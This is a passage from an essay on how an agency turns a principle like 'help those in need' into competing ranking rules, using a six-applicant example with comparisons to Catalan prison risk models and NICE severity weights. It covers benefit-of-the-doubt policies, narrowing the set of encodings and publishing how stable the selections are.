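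People may also change their principle when they see what it implies. Someone who supported "help those in need" might reject A and realize that they care more about benefit than they had thought. The agency can use that answer to improve its policy, but it should say that the principle has changed rather than present the new rule as what the council originally meant. For rules that apply to very different cases, such as NICE's severity weights, an agency would also have to test whether people's answers about a few examples hold for other cases.

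### Deciding in everyone's favour

The lowest-risk policy proposed for Catalan prisons gives inmates the benefit of any disagreement between models. An agency could do the same with encodings by helping everyone whom at least one encoding selects. Of the six applicants, only F gets nothing under all four encodings, so this would require five places and is impossible with three.

This would be possible if the agency were deciding whom to exempt from a fee, because it could exempt one applicant without having to refuse another. Someone would still have to bear the cost, as happens when NICE applies the higher severity weight.

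Roth and colleagues would give Kasey the benefit of the doubt on the condition that few people are in the same position, which is also harder for the agency to meet. Reconciliation can reduce the number of disputed cases before an institution has to give anyone the benefit of the doubt. The agency starts with four disputed applicants out of six and has no such way to reduce that number.

The policy would also give the agency a financial reason to keep its defensible set small. Each new encoding can only add to the people the agency has to help, so officials who want to save money would argue that rival readings are unreasonable. Applicants would have the opposite incentive and could propose increasingly strained readings that favour them. A body with no stake in the budget, such as a court or an ombudsman, would be better placed to decide which encodings count.

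### Narrowing the set and publishing the results

An institution can also reduce disagreement by adding requirements. The Catalan prison service has reason to want models that have small gaps in error rates and never penalize progress, whether or not these requirements reduce multiplicity. The requirements are therefore better reasons to exclude a model than wanting fewer models.

The same standard applies to encodings. If jobseekers should never lose a place because their need has increased, the agency can exclude rules that allow this. But excluding the need ranking because it causes most of the disagreement would reduce the published ambiguity without giving A a reason. Rewriting a principle carries the same risk, since the new wording may produce agreement by requiring less, as it did with the rule about torture.

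After narrowing the set of encodings, the institution can publish how much the choice among those left still matters. Watson-Daniels and colleagues propose reporting the share of places that go to stable cases. If the share is very low, they say, the institution may need to think harder about which model to use, or whether to use one at all. B is the only one of the three selected applicants who would keep a place under all four encodings, so the agency would report a share of one third.

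That figure should prompt the agency to discuss its principle further, but it does not settle which encoding to adopt. It may also lead to appeals that the agency cannot grant. C could show from the published results that two of the four encodings would have given C a place. If the agency agreed and had no fourth place to offer, it would have to take one from D or E, each of whom could point to at least two encodings that favour them.
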